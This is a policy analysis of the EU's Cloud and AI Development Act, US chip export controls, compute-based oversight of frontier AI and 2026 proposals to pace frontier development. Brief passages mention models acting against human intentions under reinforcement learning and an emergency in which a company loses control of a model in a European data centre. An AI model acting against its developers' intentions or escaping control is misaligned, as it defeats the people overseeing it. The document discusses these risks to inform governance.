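CADA would turn parts of these tests into rules for public buyers. Its assurance levels apply to cloud services, including remote access to AI systems. The European Commission's *Annexes to the Cloud and AI Development Act* (2026) list the criteria for each level. To reach a level, a service must also meet the criteria for all lower levels. The last column shows the Commission's estimates of how public contracts would divide among the levels, as Propp reports them.

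| Level | Main requirements | Open to US-controlled providers? | Share of contracts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | provider established in the EU; machines and customer data in the EU unless the buyer wants otherwise; self-assessment | probably, through an EU subsidiary | about 70% |
| 2 | staff and technical support in the EU; independent audit; measures that stop foreign states from getting data or disrupting the service; no use of the data to train foreign-run AI | disputed | about 20% |
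| 3 | staff who are EU citizens; no foreign control of the provider or its subcontractors | only if the Commission recognises their home country | under 10% |
| 4 | highest cybersecurity certificate; no foreign control over the development and maintenance of the software | no | about 1% |

Even at level 1, a foreign-controlled provider must guarantee that no law or practice in its home country makes it report software vulnerabilities to the authorities before they are known to have been exploited. China has such reporting rules, and Propp thinks some American rules may also conflict with the condition. A strict reading could shut American companies out of every level, which the Commission can't intend if it expects their subsidiaries to compete for most contracts.

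Lawyers disagree about level 2. The Irish law firm William Fry, in *EU's Data Sovereignty Response to US AI Bans*, considers both lower levels open to the American hyperscalers. Propp is more doubtful, because a provider can't simply promise to disobey the CLOUD Act or US sanctions. A technical barrier would be more convincing. If only the customer holds the encryption keys, the provider has nothing readable to hand over. This works well for stored files, but for a model to summarise a document, the text must be readable somewhere inside the machine.

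Within a year of CADA's entry into force, and every two years after that, each member state would identify the public activities that help preserve public order and assign each one level 2, 3 or 4. These activities could be in defence, policing, justice and border control, or in sectors such as energy and health. All other public bodies would have to use at least level 1. A public body required by an assessment to change provider would have at most 12 months to move. The Commission would set the method and could overrule a government that chose an unsuitable level.

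Inside Global Tech's *The EU Cloud and AI Development Act in Depth* (2026) points out that cloud providers won't know what their customers need until governments finish these assessments. Jones Day's *European Commission's Proposed Cloud Sovereignty Framework Creates New Compliance Tiers* (2026) gives late 2027 as the target for adopting the law. On that timetable, the first assessments would be due around the end of 2028, and some public bodies would still be moving their data in late 2029.

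Buyers could depart from the rules if no adequate alternative existed, if a similar tender in the previous year had drawn no suitable bids, or if compliance would cost disproportionately more. The first exception could be broad. In 2023 France's data protection authority and courts concluded that only Microsoft could run the Health Data Hub, which holds French residents' health data. France has since decided to move the hub to a French provider, so a lack of alternatives may not last.

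CADA's levels expressly exclude hardware. The machines must be in the EU, but a level 4 service could run entirely on Nvidia chips. Elsewhere, CADA encourages European hardware by having public buyers of innovative cloud services and AI systems consider each bidder's contribution to the European supply chain, but this factor may not decide who wins the contract. One recital also excludes AI models from the levels, so the service that delivers a model has to qualify but the model doesn't. A defence ministry could apparently reach level 4 with an American model on American chips, provided that Europeans controlled the cloud service.

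The levels test location, ownership and the supply of software, but not the supply of AI chips, where the EU is weakest. The Commission had little choice, because almost no service could qualify for level 4 today if it required European AI chips.

### How a third country can qualify

Article 18 offers foreign-controlled providers a way into level 3, though never into level 4. The Commission could recognise their home country if it met all six conditions:

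- It has an EU "adequacy decision", which confirms that it protects personal data well enough.
- It has no power over the provider that conflicts with EU rules on access to non-personal data.
- It can't compel the provider to degrade or interrupt a service, or to apply sanctions that have no basis in EU or national law.
- It does nothing to impede the provider's supply of state-of-the-art technology.
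- It keeps its market open to EU cloud providers.
- It gives EU-controlled providers equivalent access to its public contracts.

The United States has an adequacy decision for commercial data transfers but would probably fail the next three conditions because of the CLOUD Act, its sanctions and its export controls. William Fry reports that Virkkunen, the Commissioner in charge, conceded that American companies would find it very difficult to reach the highest levels while the CLOUD Act is in force.

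Closer partners might struggle to qualify too. The Commission discussed its plans with Japan, Switzerland and the United Kingdom, which all have adequacy decisions but also their own sanctions laws. They could meet the third condition only if the Commission read it generously.

### The charge of discrimination

CCIA, a trade association whose members include Amazon and Google, criticized the proposal on the day it came out. CCIA Europe's *Discriminatory EU Cloud and AI Development Act Risks Severe Market Fragmentation* (2026) argues that CADA excludes trusted providers because of their headquarters and corporate structure, rather than judging them on technical security. It also argues that no major technology-producing country, nor the EU itself, meets the conditions of Article 18, and that 27 separate risk assessments would break up the single market. CCIA also objects to Article 31, under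 which the Commission could extend similar assessments to private companies in critical sectors, such as banks and energy suppliers. *Joint statement by international industry associations* (2026), from CCIA and other groups, repeats the objection to rules based on foreign ownership.

The Commission calls its approach transparent and non-discriminatory, and says most public services wouldn't need the highest levels. It estimates that about nine in ten contracts would be at levels 1 and 2. A stronger reply is that the technical criteria CCIA wants wouldn't solve the legal problem, because an American cloud provider with perfect security would still have to obey American courts.

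CCIA is largely right about Article 18. Belgium, Denmark, France, Ireland and Spain can all compel companies to produce evidence held abroad, according to Propp, and EU sanctions have led an American provider to suspend service to an entity outside the EU. But the levels are meant to protect Europe from the powers of foreign governments, so the EU can consistently trust its own.

CADA does discriminate, in that it could treat two equally secure providers differently at level 3 because of who controls them. The United States is more open on this point. Its FedRAMP scheme also sorts government cloud services into tiers, but foreign companies can qualify for the highest tier.

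If the aim is to protect European industry, the protection is modest. OVHcloud has estimated that 15% of Europe's public procurement would have to be closed to foreign competitors for it to reach a competitive size. Levels 3 and 4 would cover at most about 11% of contracts, and all European providers would share them. The comparison is rough because a few defence contracts could be worth more than hundreds of small ones.

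Some European providers also expect to lose. Lauwereys (2026) reports in *EU's Cloud and AI Development Act will increase dependency on US tech* that CISPE, an association of cloud companies, warned that most independent providers couldn't meet CADA's conditions and that dependence on American technology would grow. The Commission replied that sovereignty depends on whether the technology comes from Europe, not on the provider's nationality. That is hard to reconcile with its own annex, where level 3 depends on who controls the provider and hardware doesn't count.

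### How far American chip rules reach

American export law still applies to a chip after its sale. Under the Foreign Direct Product Rule, it also covers many chips that foreign factories make with American technology. Shamir and Negele acknowledge that this rule could undercut their claim that chips in Europe become subject to European legal obligations.

The US changed the terms on which Europeans could buy advanced chips twice between January and May 2025, without any European decision. Since November 2023 exporters have needed a licence to supply these chips to any company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China, even if the company receives them in another country. In January 2025 the Diffusion Rule added worldwide licence requirements, according to Hogan Lovells' *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors*. In May the US government announced that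 it wouldn't enforce the new requirements, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits*.

The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs the controls, confirmed in guidance in May 2026 that the 2023 requirement still applied. Holland & Knight (2026) quotes a passage saying that bona fide data centre operators needn't stop using or servicing their chips because of the guidance "until further notice". The guidance was about companies linked to China, so an ordinary European operator had little reason to worry. But "until further notice" suggests that BIS believes it could order operators abroad to stop using chips they have already installed.

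The rule of November 2026 goes further. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that it requires a licence for advanced chips in data centres that provide "significant" compute to companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. BIS (2026) describes the aim as stopping these companies from getting around export limits by renting chips remotely in third countries.

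American licensing rules could limit whom a European data centre may serve. Volvo Cars is based in Gothenburg, but its majority owner, Geely, is based in Hangzhou, China. If Volvo rented a large block of chips in Sweden to train driving software, the data centre's operator could need an American licence, even if the operator was Swedish and the site passed the ownership test.

Designing chips in Europe wouldn't fully solve the problem either. Under the US rules, factories must presume that certain advanced chips are subject to export controls unless the designer has approved or authorised status. The November rule leaves factories fewer ways to rebut that presumption. A European start-up that had its AI chips made in Taiwan might therefore need American approval to sell them freely.

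### Does hosting chips buy bargaining power?

The November rule is also some evidence that hosting data centres doesn't make a country strategically indispensable enough to avoid export controls. It adds licence requirements for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, because the chips might end up in China. Malaysia and Singapore are covered even though they host large data centre industries. Buyers with an American headquarters or parent are exempt if the exporter reports the sale. An American cloud company can therefore keep adding chips to its data centre in Malaysia without a licence, while a Malaysian competitor has to apply for one.

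The EU is in a stronger position than Malaysia, mainly because chipmakers can't do without ASML. Data centres are easier to replace. If the EU made difficult demands, a developer could build its next site in Texas or Abu Dhabi, and Shamir and Negele accept that Europe can't easily match the Gulf's energy prices. The Gulf campuses also show that a host may have to make concessions to get chips.

Sites that already exist give the EU more leverage. An owner that has spent billions on a data centre can't quickly move it home. An American administration that considered cutting off a European ministry would have to weigh the risk to American-owned property that is subject to European law, which might deter a reckless decision. But the EU would find it hard to carry out a threat to seize or shut down a site, because doing so would frighten off future investors. The leverage also shrinks as the chips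 age.

In a shortage, hosting compute helps Europeans only if they have a claim on the capacity. The American company in Sweden could rent its chips to a customer in California who paid more. Gigafactory contracts would reserve some computing time for public bodies, but CADA's acceleration zones would not.

The EU has tried to improve its access to chips more directly, through letters of intent with AMD, Nvidia and Qualcomm. Such letters usually record plans without binding the parties to them. Having three suppliers is useful if one of them sells out or raises its prices, though all three rely on a small number of factories in Asia. It offers no protection against a US export ban, because all three companies are American, and only the US government could give the EU a firm assurance about export licences.

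The Portulans Institute proposes a fallback of chips already installed in a data centre under European control, with a copy of the model stored on site. This system could keep running for several years after an export ban, and for a hospital that is probably more useful than bargaining power. The reserve would be too small for everyone, so governments would have to decide in advance which services could use it.

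## The case for compute as a means of overseeing frontier AI

A government can't oversee frontier AI unless it knows who is building it. Compute is a good place to start looking, because a building full of chips is much harder to hide than an algorithm. Sastry and colleagues set out this argument in 2024, and Shamir and Negele later gave a version of it as one reason to build data centres in Europe. But the original argument is about tracking and controlling chips wherever they are, so it doesn't show that a country has to host them.

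### Four properties of compute

Developers make AI models from data, algorithms and compute. Data, algorithms and finished models are easy to copy. Chips are physical objects, and Sastry and colleagues argue that four properties make them easier to govern.

Compute is detectable, because training a frontier model takes thousands of chips and a great deal of electricity. It is excludable, because a supplier can refuse to deliver a chip, whereas nobody can take back an algorithm after publication. It is also quantifiable. An inspector who knows how many chips a developer used, how busy they were and for how long can estimate the size of a training run:

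Total FLOP = number of chips × peak FLOP/s per chip × utilisation × time in seconds

Running 10,000 H100s at a third of full speed for 30 days would perform about 1.7 × 10²⁵ operations. The supply chain for compute is also concentrated, so a government with influence over Nvidia and TSMC has influence over most of the world's supply of AI chips.

Frontier training runs may be getting harder to detect. RAND's *Pooling Europe's compute* recommends preparing European sites for distributed training, in which several data centres work on one model. Utilities are typically more willing to supply several smaller sites than a single multi-gigawatt one. But a training run spread over ten 100 MW sites would be harder to notice from outside, since many ordinary data centres are that size.

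Excludability has a gap too, because a company that can't buy chips may be able to rent them remotely.

### From seeing to enforcing

Sastry and colleagues first discuss how tracking compute could help regulators see who is developing advanced AI. An international registry of AI chips would record who owns them, and reports from cloud companies and developers would show who had used an unusually large number at once. These records would not show whether the resulting model was dangerous, but a regulator would know which developer to question early enough to act.

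A government could then use compute to steer development, for instance by giving more of it to beneficial projects or by slowing the overall pace of progress. The ideas for enforcement are more speculative. Manufacturers could limit how many chips can exchange data at high speed, so that nobody could build a very large cluster from them. A large training run could also require digital approval from several parties, much as some bank transfers need two signatures. In 2024, some of the paper's ideas were already being piloted, while others still needed fundamental research.

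The paper's 19 authors disagreed about which of these mechanisms, if any, would be desirable. They warned that reporting could expose personal data and trade secrets, and that controls on compute could concentrate power in whoever runs them. Strict controls also give developers a reason to evade them or switch to other suppliers. The paper therefore recommended controls only for risks that justify acting in advance, with regular reviews and procedural safeguards.

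They also wanted to leave small-scale computing alone. This protects universities and ordinary businesses, but a system built around large clusters would miss some narrow models that have dangerous capabilities and need little compute. They accept this limit and say such models need other kinds of regulation.

### What the law requires in December 2026

A compute threshold is a quantity of training compute above which a law places duties on a model's developer. Its main advantage is that a developer knows roughly how much compute a training run will take before it starts, whereas nobody can test a model until it exists.

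The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP has capabilities high enough to pose "systemic risk". The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks, evaluate the model, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. The developer can contest the presumption, and the Commission can designate a model below this threshold if it is just as capable. These duties have applied since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2026.

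That threshold is low for today's machines. At a third of full speed, Colossus 1 would pass it in about 21 hours and JUPITER in about nine days.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, sets a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP, including compute from later fine-tuning. Developers above the threshold with annual revenue of more than $500 million must publish a safety framework and send California summaries of their risk assessments for models they use internally. Similar laws in New York and Illinois take effect on 1 January 2027. No comparable federal duty has existed since President Trump revoked the 2023 executive order. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes a voluntary September agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight.

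Cloud companies bill customers by the chip and the hour, so they already hold much of the information that an authority would want. The AI Act doesn't require them to report large training runs. In January 2024, the US Commerce Department proposed requiring American cloud companies to report such runs by foreign customers, but it had not adopted the rule when Trump revoked the executive order behind the proposal a year later. Reporting by cloud companies would also miss developers that own their clusters, as xAI does in Memphis.

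Rules on customer identification have made more progress, mostly for reasons of national security. Under the American rule of November 2026, a data centre operator must find out whether a large customer has a Chinese parent company. The Future Society's *What compute on European soil might buy Europe* (2026) reports that the House of Representatives has also passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would let the Commerce Department license remote access to American technology. In the EU, gigafactory operators will have to screen their users. These rules concern who the customer is, so a customer that passes the check can train whatever it likes without telling anyone.

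Hardware-based verification could close that gap. In the usual design, a chip or a device attached to it produces a signed record of the software the chip has run, which an inspector can check without seeing the underlying data. According to The Future Society, existing techniques can confirm that an output came from the model a developer claims to be running, using roughly 1% more computing. Proving what happened during a whole training run is harder. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) lists the open problems, which include protecting trade secrets and resisting tampering by states that physically possess the chips.

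Neither the AI Act nor SB 53 requires hardware verification. In the United States, the proposed Chip Security Act would require a way to check the location of exported chips. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, supports it and two other chip bills, according to *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Knowing a chip's location would help against smuggling but wouldn't show what the chip was doing.

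### What hosting adds

The AI Act's duties are based on market jurisdiction, meaning they apply once a developer places a model on the EU market, for example by selling access to it in France. Hosting jurisdiction is a state's authority over the buildings, machines and companies on its territory.

Market jurisdiction gives the EU a lot of influence, because few developers want to lose 450 million potential users. But the AI Act probably wouldn't cover a model that a company keeps for its own research and never offers to anyone, even if the company trained it in Finland, because such a model generally isn't on the market. This exception mattered less when a developer's most capable model was usually one it meant to sell soon, but developers now use unreleased models to help build the next ones.

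The Future Society suggests that hosting could give future laws a firmer jurisdictional basis than "placing on the market" alone. That is plausible, but CADA isn't such a law, so the EU would still have to pass one.

Shamir and Negele argue that hardware monitoring and audits become "more feasible" if European authorities have physical and legal access to the machines. They are clearly right about hardware monitoring, because someone has to check that the chips are the ones the owner declared and that nobody has tampered with the monitoring device. A European inspector can't do this in Texas without American consent.

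The Commission can already demand documents from a developer, test its model and order the model off the EU market, wherever the chips are. The claim that Europe has little collective ability to hold foreign providers to their safety commitments without using compute as a means of oversight therefore goes too far.

The case for compute is harder to make for audits, because auditors mostly lack access to the inside of the model. Developers often refuse it for fear that trade secrets or the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) could leak. The Future Society proposes secure enclaves, closed-off sets of chips on which auditors could study a model without being able to copy it. One enclave would need between tens and a few hundred GPUs, at most about 1% of JUPITER, so Europe could build several without adding much capacity.

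A larger build-out might still help indirectly. A developer that already kept a frontier model in a European data centre would find it easier to open an enclave there than to send the weights to a separate site. For that to happen, both developers and the US government would first have to trust European data centres with developers' most valuable models.

### One model, trained in Texas and served from Finland

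Suppose a Californian company trains a model in Texas using 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, then serves it to European customers from an American-owned data centre in Finland.

| Authority | What it could inspect | What it could stop | Does the Finnish site matter? |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Commission | technical documents, and the model itself through remote access or source code | the model's availability in the EU; it can also fine the company up to 3% of worldwide turnover | hardly |
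| Finnish authorities | the building, its power use and, with a suitable legal order, customer records and machines | the operation of the site, if it breaks Finnish law | yes |
| State of California | the safety framework, incident reports and summaries of internal risk assessments | nothing directly, but it can seek fines | no |
| US government | export records and whatever the company shares voluntarily | chip exports and foreign access to the model | only for the supply of chips |

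Only the Finnish authorities are close to the machines, but they might not learn much there. They could count the chips and measure the electricity, and an expert could probably tell from the pattern of activity whether the site was training a model or running one. But the weights and the customers' questions would normally be encrypted. Finding out whether the model could help someone make a biological weapon would require testing it, which the Commission can do from Brussels.

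Closing the site wouldn't necessarily take the model away from Europeans either, because the company could serve them from Texas with a slightly longer delay. A Commission order to withdraw the model would apply whether it was served from Finland or Texas. The US government could act more abruptly. According to The Future Society, it issued an export-control directive in June 2026 ordering Anthropic to cut off non-American access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, days after their release. A similar order could lead the company to remove the model from the Finnish site remotely.

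Physical control would be most useful in an emergency. If a company lost control of a model running in Finland, or refused to obey an order, the Finnish authorities could have the power cut without the company's cooperation or passwords. This wouldn't stop copies running elsewhere.

If the company instead trains the model in Finland and uses it only for its own research, most of the Commission's powers would probably not apply, and Finland would have the most leverage over the company. A large training run takes weeks, and moving it to another country would be slow and expensive, so the company would take a threat to halt it seriously. But Finland would first need a law that let it ask what the run was for. This is the best argument for hosting as a means of oversight, and it applies only to sites where developers train frontier models. A site that only runs models for customers adds much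 less oversight.

### Does compute still track capability?

A compute threshold is useful only if the models above it are generally more capable than those below it. This is true when the differences in compute are large, but the relationship has weakened, partly because developers need less compute each year to reach the same result.

*Algorithmic progress in language models* cites an earlier estimate that the training compute needed for a given level of performance halved every nine months. At that rate, performance that takes 10²⁶ FLOP of training today would take 10²⁵ in two and a half years. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, found somewhat slower progress when they trained small models using public methods and data from each year between 2019 and 2025. Better data made training 12 times as efficient, and better model designs 3.7 times. If the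 two gains multiply, the compute requirement fell by a factor of about 44, which is a halving every 13 months. Their largest experiments used a millionth of the EU's compute threshold, so the rate could be quite different for frontier models.

If the compute threshold stays fixed, the models just below it become more capable every year. Legislators could lower the threshold to keep up, but it would then cover more and more developers that are far from the frontier.

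Developers have also changed how they train models. In pretraining, a model learns to predict text, and in reinforcement learning it practises tasks such as programming and is rewarded for good results. GPT-4.5 was one of the two largest pretraining runs known to Redwood Research when it published *What's going on with AI progress and trends?* (2025), but it didn't seem qualitatively much better than models trained with much less compute. On a capability index that Anthropic uses, GPT-4.5 scored 137, while o3, an OpenAI model with more reinforcement learning, scored 149. The Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应* (2026), reports these figures from an article by Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer. The laws in Europe and California count compute from both stages, but GPT-4.5 would probably still have crossed their thresholds first.

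Training thresholds also miss the compute that reasoning models use at inference, when spending more time on a problem improves their results. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found that progress sped up at about the time when developers began to use more inference compute and more reinforcement learning, although one of its four measures, a programming test that allows only five attempts and no outside tools, showed no acceleration. Forethought's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* notes that charts of these gains usually have a logarithmic cost axis, so each equal step up in capability multiplies the cost. Running a model this way on a large scale would therefore still require many chips, and a data centre operator could see how many.

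The newest evidence comes from OpenAI, which in November published the pretraining loss of 13 models. Loss measures how badly a model predicts text it hasn't seen, here OpenAI's own code, so lower is better. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for the AI evaluation organisation METR, calculated that loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026. Since February 2026 it has fallen at a rate of 0.156 a year, about seven times as fast.

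It isn't clear how much of this came from compute. In *gw's Shortform*, on the forum LessWrong, gw (2026) argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then solved the problem and applied two years of research at once. If this is right, a regulator counting FLOP would have noticed the larger training runs but not the effect of the accumulated research.

METR's investigation of Anthropic, summarised in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), provides stronger evidence that progress can speed up without extra compute. METR spent 11 weeks examining internal data and estimated that Anthropic was improving its models at about twice its previous pace on well-defined tasks. That estimate is uncertain, ranging from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the analysis. The researchers were confident that faster growth in training compute didn't explain the change, and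 tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to help from AI. Anthropic redacted much of the best evidence from the public version.

Open-weight models, which anyone can download, further weaken the link between compute and capability. A developer with less compute can partly catch up by training on the outputs of a stronger model, a technique called distillation. The Future Society considers it an open question whether developers will keep releasing open models close to the frontier. Once developers have published a model's weights, no authority can recall them by closing a data centre.

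Compute is still relevant to oversight. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, notes that Anthropic's research roughly doubled in speed without running short of compute for experiments, but thinks a shortage could still slow progress later. Every leading developer still depends on enormous clusters, so an authority can use compute to identify the few companies it should watch, although compute is a poor way to rank their models.

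### The 2026 proposals to slow frontier development

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei called on the industry to improve its models more slowly so that work on preventing risks could keep up, an approach known as pacing. Several detailed proposals appeared between August and December, and each would require some knowledge of how developers use their compute.

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed a limit on pretraining loss. Developers would agree not to push loss below a certain level until they could better understand and monitor AI behaviour. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) calls the measure perplexity, another way of expressing loss. Unlike compute, it reflects better algorithms and data as well as more chips. A METR employee quoted in Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) considers it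 a clear improvement for that reason.

Kaplan (2026) objects in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that loss does not account for reinforcement learning. According to 凤凰网, he also worries that a limit would push developers towards reinforcement learning, which he thinks carries a greater risk of models acting against human intentions. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, gives the example of GPT-4o and o3, which had roughly the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149.

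Comparing companies would also be difficult. Models process text in small pieces called tokens, and Davidmanheim (2026) explains in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* that Anthropic uses more tokens per word than OpenAI. Anthropic's models therefore get a lower loss per token and would seem closer to the limit than they are.

A company could deliberately make its loss look worse. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives the example of a model that never uses the letter Z, which could be extremely capable but would have infinite perplexity. Auditors would spot that trick, but they would have to read the training code and data to find subtler ones. A country that hosted the data centre could tell them that a large run was under way, but very little about its loss.

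Another approach limits how developers divide their compute. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) suggests that developers might have to spend at least 70% of it on serving outside customers and 25% on safety research, and publish the code and results of that research. That would leave 5% for everything else, including training stronger models. Auditors would need to know a developer's total compute, including any rented from several cloud companies, and what each part was used for. Chip registries and cloud reports could supply the total, but only people with access to the developer's internal records could check the uses, because the same chips can serve customers and run research.

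California's SB 27, a version of this idea introduced in the legislature on 8 December 2026, would cap the share of compute that very large developers may use for frontier research and development from April 2027. According to *Analyzing SB 27* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), it would apply to companies that spent more than $1 billion on such work in the past 12 months and have trained at least one model with more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The spending test addresses one weakness of compute thresholds by exempting, for example, a university that crossed 10²⁵ FLOP on a cheap future machine.

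In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei favors a legally required wait of 60 to 90 days before a new model can be used to build its successor, along with risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators who work inside the companies. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait and is delaying pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, Parekh reports in *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'* (2026). To enforce a waiting period, an evaluator would need to know when a model finished training and what the company's own researchers had used it for. Compute records could help to show that the company hadn't trained an undeclared model during the wait.

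They would also help an evaluator work out why progress was speeding up. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) describes a threshold in Anthropic's safety policy. The company reaches it when progress is twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much to research, and the cause is plausibly AI and not extra compute. An evaluator can't judge the cause without knowing how much compute the company has added.

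For all of these proposals, the developer holds the most useful information. A government that hosted a developer's clusters could check some of what the developer reported, such as the number of chips and how much power they used. It might also catch a large undeclared training run. But most frontier training happens in the United States, so European governments could do this only for the small share of training that developers chose to run in Europe.

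Building more data centres could also make pacing harder to sustain. Larsen and colleagues warn of an "overhang", meaning unused potential that builds up while a limit is in force. If developers had to move compute from research to customers, they could move it back when the limit ended and advance very quickly. The more capacity they had added during the limit, the bigger the jump could be. Governments can easily combine oversight with data centre expansion. The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) reports that Trump backed a rapid expansion of data centres at the same event where the companies agreed to independent audits.

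## The case for treating compute programmes as industrial policy, and its critics

The main reason to want data centres in large numbers is economic, since a fallback for hospitals needs only a modest amount of compute and oversight depends more on reporting rules than on capacity. Supporters argue that Europe builds too few data centres, that this holds back companies that would use AI, and that governments could remove the main obstacles cheaply. Critics doubt that there is a shortage, and expect American companies to take most of the profit while local residents put up with the demand for electricity, water and land.

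CADA is industrial policy by most definitions. Global Trade Alert (2026), which monitors trade policy worldwide, lists it as four measures likely to harm foreign competitors, including a local-content incentive and two changes to public procurement. That alone doesn't make it bad policy. The European Commission points out that American cloud companies also grew with public help. The CIA awarded Amazon a $600 million contract in 2013, and other agencies followed with larger ones. But Amazon had already been selling cloud services for years, so the contracts expanded an already successful business.

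### Why the market might build too little

Much of the economic argument goes back to the 2024 report on European competitiveness by Mario Draghi, a former president of the European Central Bank. According to the European Commission's summary, Draghi wanted the EU to keep a foothold in areas such as sovereign cloud services, expand computing capacity at home, and ensure innovators could find money and talent. The Commission adds that when local capacity runs short, European companies use foreign machines and technology investors go elsewhere.

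The Commission estimates that the EU had 12.4 GW of data centre capacity in 2025, almost 3 GW less than customers wanted. Only 7.4% of space in Europe's main markets was vacant, and the asking price for a small lease had risen by 51% since 2022. The EU has 20% of the world's capacity and the United States has 42%, although their economies are similar in size.

Developers aren't building data centres fast enough, even though high prices should encourage them to. The Commission blames slow permits, scarce land, grid queues and a lack of capital. Bulgaria's zoning rules, for example, have no category for data centres. A grid connection takes three to five years in Italy or Spain and seven to ten in Frankfurt, Amsterdam, Paris or Dublin. Large cloud companies make the land shortage worse by buying sites and reserving power without building.

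Some of these are better reasons for government action than others. Only the state can fix slow permits. Grid queues are partly a coordination problem. A grid company doesn't want to build a line that may never be used, and a developer can't sign up customers without knowing when the power will arrive. If the government names an area in advance, both can plan for it. The argument about capital is weaker. Investors are wary of small European cloud companies largely because their American rivals are bigger and offer more, which is a competitive disadvantage but not necessarily a market failure.

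Uncertain demand is another problem. Hyperscalers can reassure lenders by committing to large amounts of data-centre space years ahead. Smaller European companies can't, so they get the remaining space on worse terms. Long-term public contracts, as in the gigafactory programme, could help.

Electricity prices are harder to change. Industrial users in the EU pay about €0.19 per kWh, compared with €0.09 in the United States and €0.08 in China, and electricity makes up 40–50% of a data centre's operating costs. Prices in Sweden and Finland are much closer to the American level. A zone in Germany, where electricity costs €0.275 per kWh, might still lose projects to those countries even with quick permits.

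### What the Commission expects CADA to cost and bring

According to the impact assessment, it takes 32 months on average to plan, build and open a data centre in the EU. An office that guides developers through the paperwork would save six months, and the acceleration zones another eight. Operators would earn money sooner and use less energy. The expected annual return on a project would rise from 9.86% to 10.70%. Investors told the Commission that this increase could make data centres more attractive than other infrastructure.

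The table gives the Commission's estimates for the parts of its preferred package that it could put a price on. The estimates cover the ten years from 2027 and are in present value, so later sums count for less.

| Who | Costs | Benefits or savings | Where the benefit comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data centre operators | €7–31 million | €8–27 billion | earlier opening, lower energy use |
| National authorities, for permits and zones | €106–236 million | €166–277 million | less duplicated administration |
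| Cloud and AI service providers | €233–484 million | €2–5.1 billion | one sovereignty audit for the whole EU |
| Public authorities, as cloud customers | €4–18 billion | €21–61 billion | joint purchasing, shared capacity, open source |
| Private companies in critical sectors | €0.5–2.6 billion | no estimate | |

The zones look like a bargain for the public, since authorities would roughly break even. But the 32-month figure is hard to reconcile with grid queues of three to ten years. Developers may apply for power long before they start the rest of the project, but if they are still waiting for it when they get the permit, a faster permit saves them little time.

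The largest savings in the table depend heavily on joint purchasing. The Commission assumes that joint purchasing will grow from 2% to 20% of public spending on cloud and AI services, and that the discount from it will rise from 10% to between 20% and 40%. Public bodies might achieve this, but nobody has tried it on that scale.

The Commission also forecasts that capacity would reach 46.3 GW in 2036 without CADA, and 65.9 GW with faster permits and national zones. At steady growth rates, the EU would triple its 2025 capacity around 2034 without the law and around 2032 with it, still later than the 2030 date that Virkkunen gave Parliament.

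*Impact assessment / Cloud and AI Development Act*, from the Commission's internal Regulatory Scrutiny Board, contains two negative opinions that preceded the Board's approval in May 2026. After its January meeting, the Board objected that the Commission hadn't established why Europe's cloud industry was uncompetitive, and called the benefit-cost ratios "not plausible". It rejected the next version too, because the benefits still seemed too high and the results appeared to depend largely on a few arbitrary assumptions, such as future market shares. A second negative opinion is normally final unless the department gets political backing to continue. The Commission submitted a third version on 30 April, and the Board approved it eight days later but asked for the summary of total costs to include the cost of moving services between cloud providers.

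Most of the Board's objections were about cloud purchasing. Agence Europe's *European Commission wants European providers of cloud services to double market share* reports that the Commission wants European companies to hold 30% of the market by 2035, up from about 15%. The Board had asked the Commission to explain better how it set this target. But in its first opinion, the Board also asked for better evidence on why capacity was insufficient, which is the basis for the acceleration zones.

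The impact assessment does not estimate how much CADA would add to the EU's GDP because the Commission considers the evidence too fragmented. The Commission expects the main gain to come from companies that use the computing, with less from construction. It estimates that new data centres will require €47–83 billion of imported chips and servers between 2025 and 2030, based on €3–4 billion of hardware per gigawatt. Epoch AI's figure for an AI data centre is $26 billion per gigawatt. If much of the new capacity is for AI, the import bill could be several times higher than the Commission expects.

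### Jobs and tax

The Commission expects 6–8 permanent jobs per megawatt, with economies of scale at sites above 50 MW. Building a 100 MW site would also employ 1,500–2,000 workers on a typical day. At 6–8 jobs per megawatt, the extra 19.6 GW the Commission forecasts for 2036 would create 118,000 to 157,000 permanent jobs. Large sites probably employ far fewer people than this rate implies. The £10 billion campus proposed in Northumberland would have 400 full-time workers, and Georgia Tech's *The economic impact of data centers* notes that data centres in rural areas often have fewer than 100.

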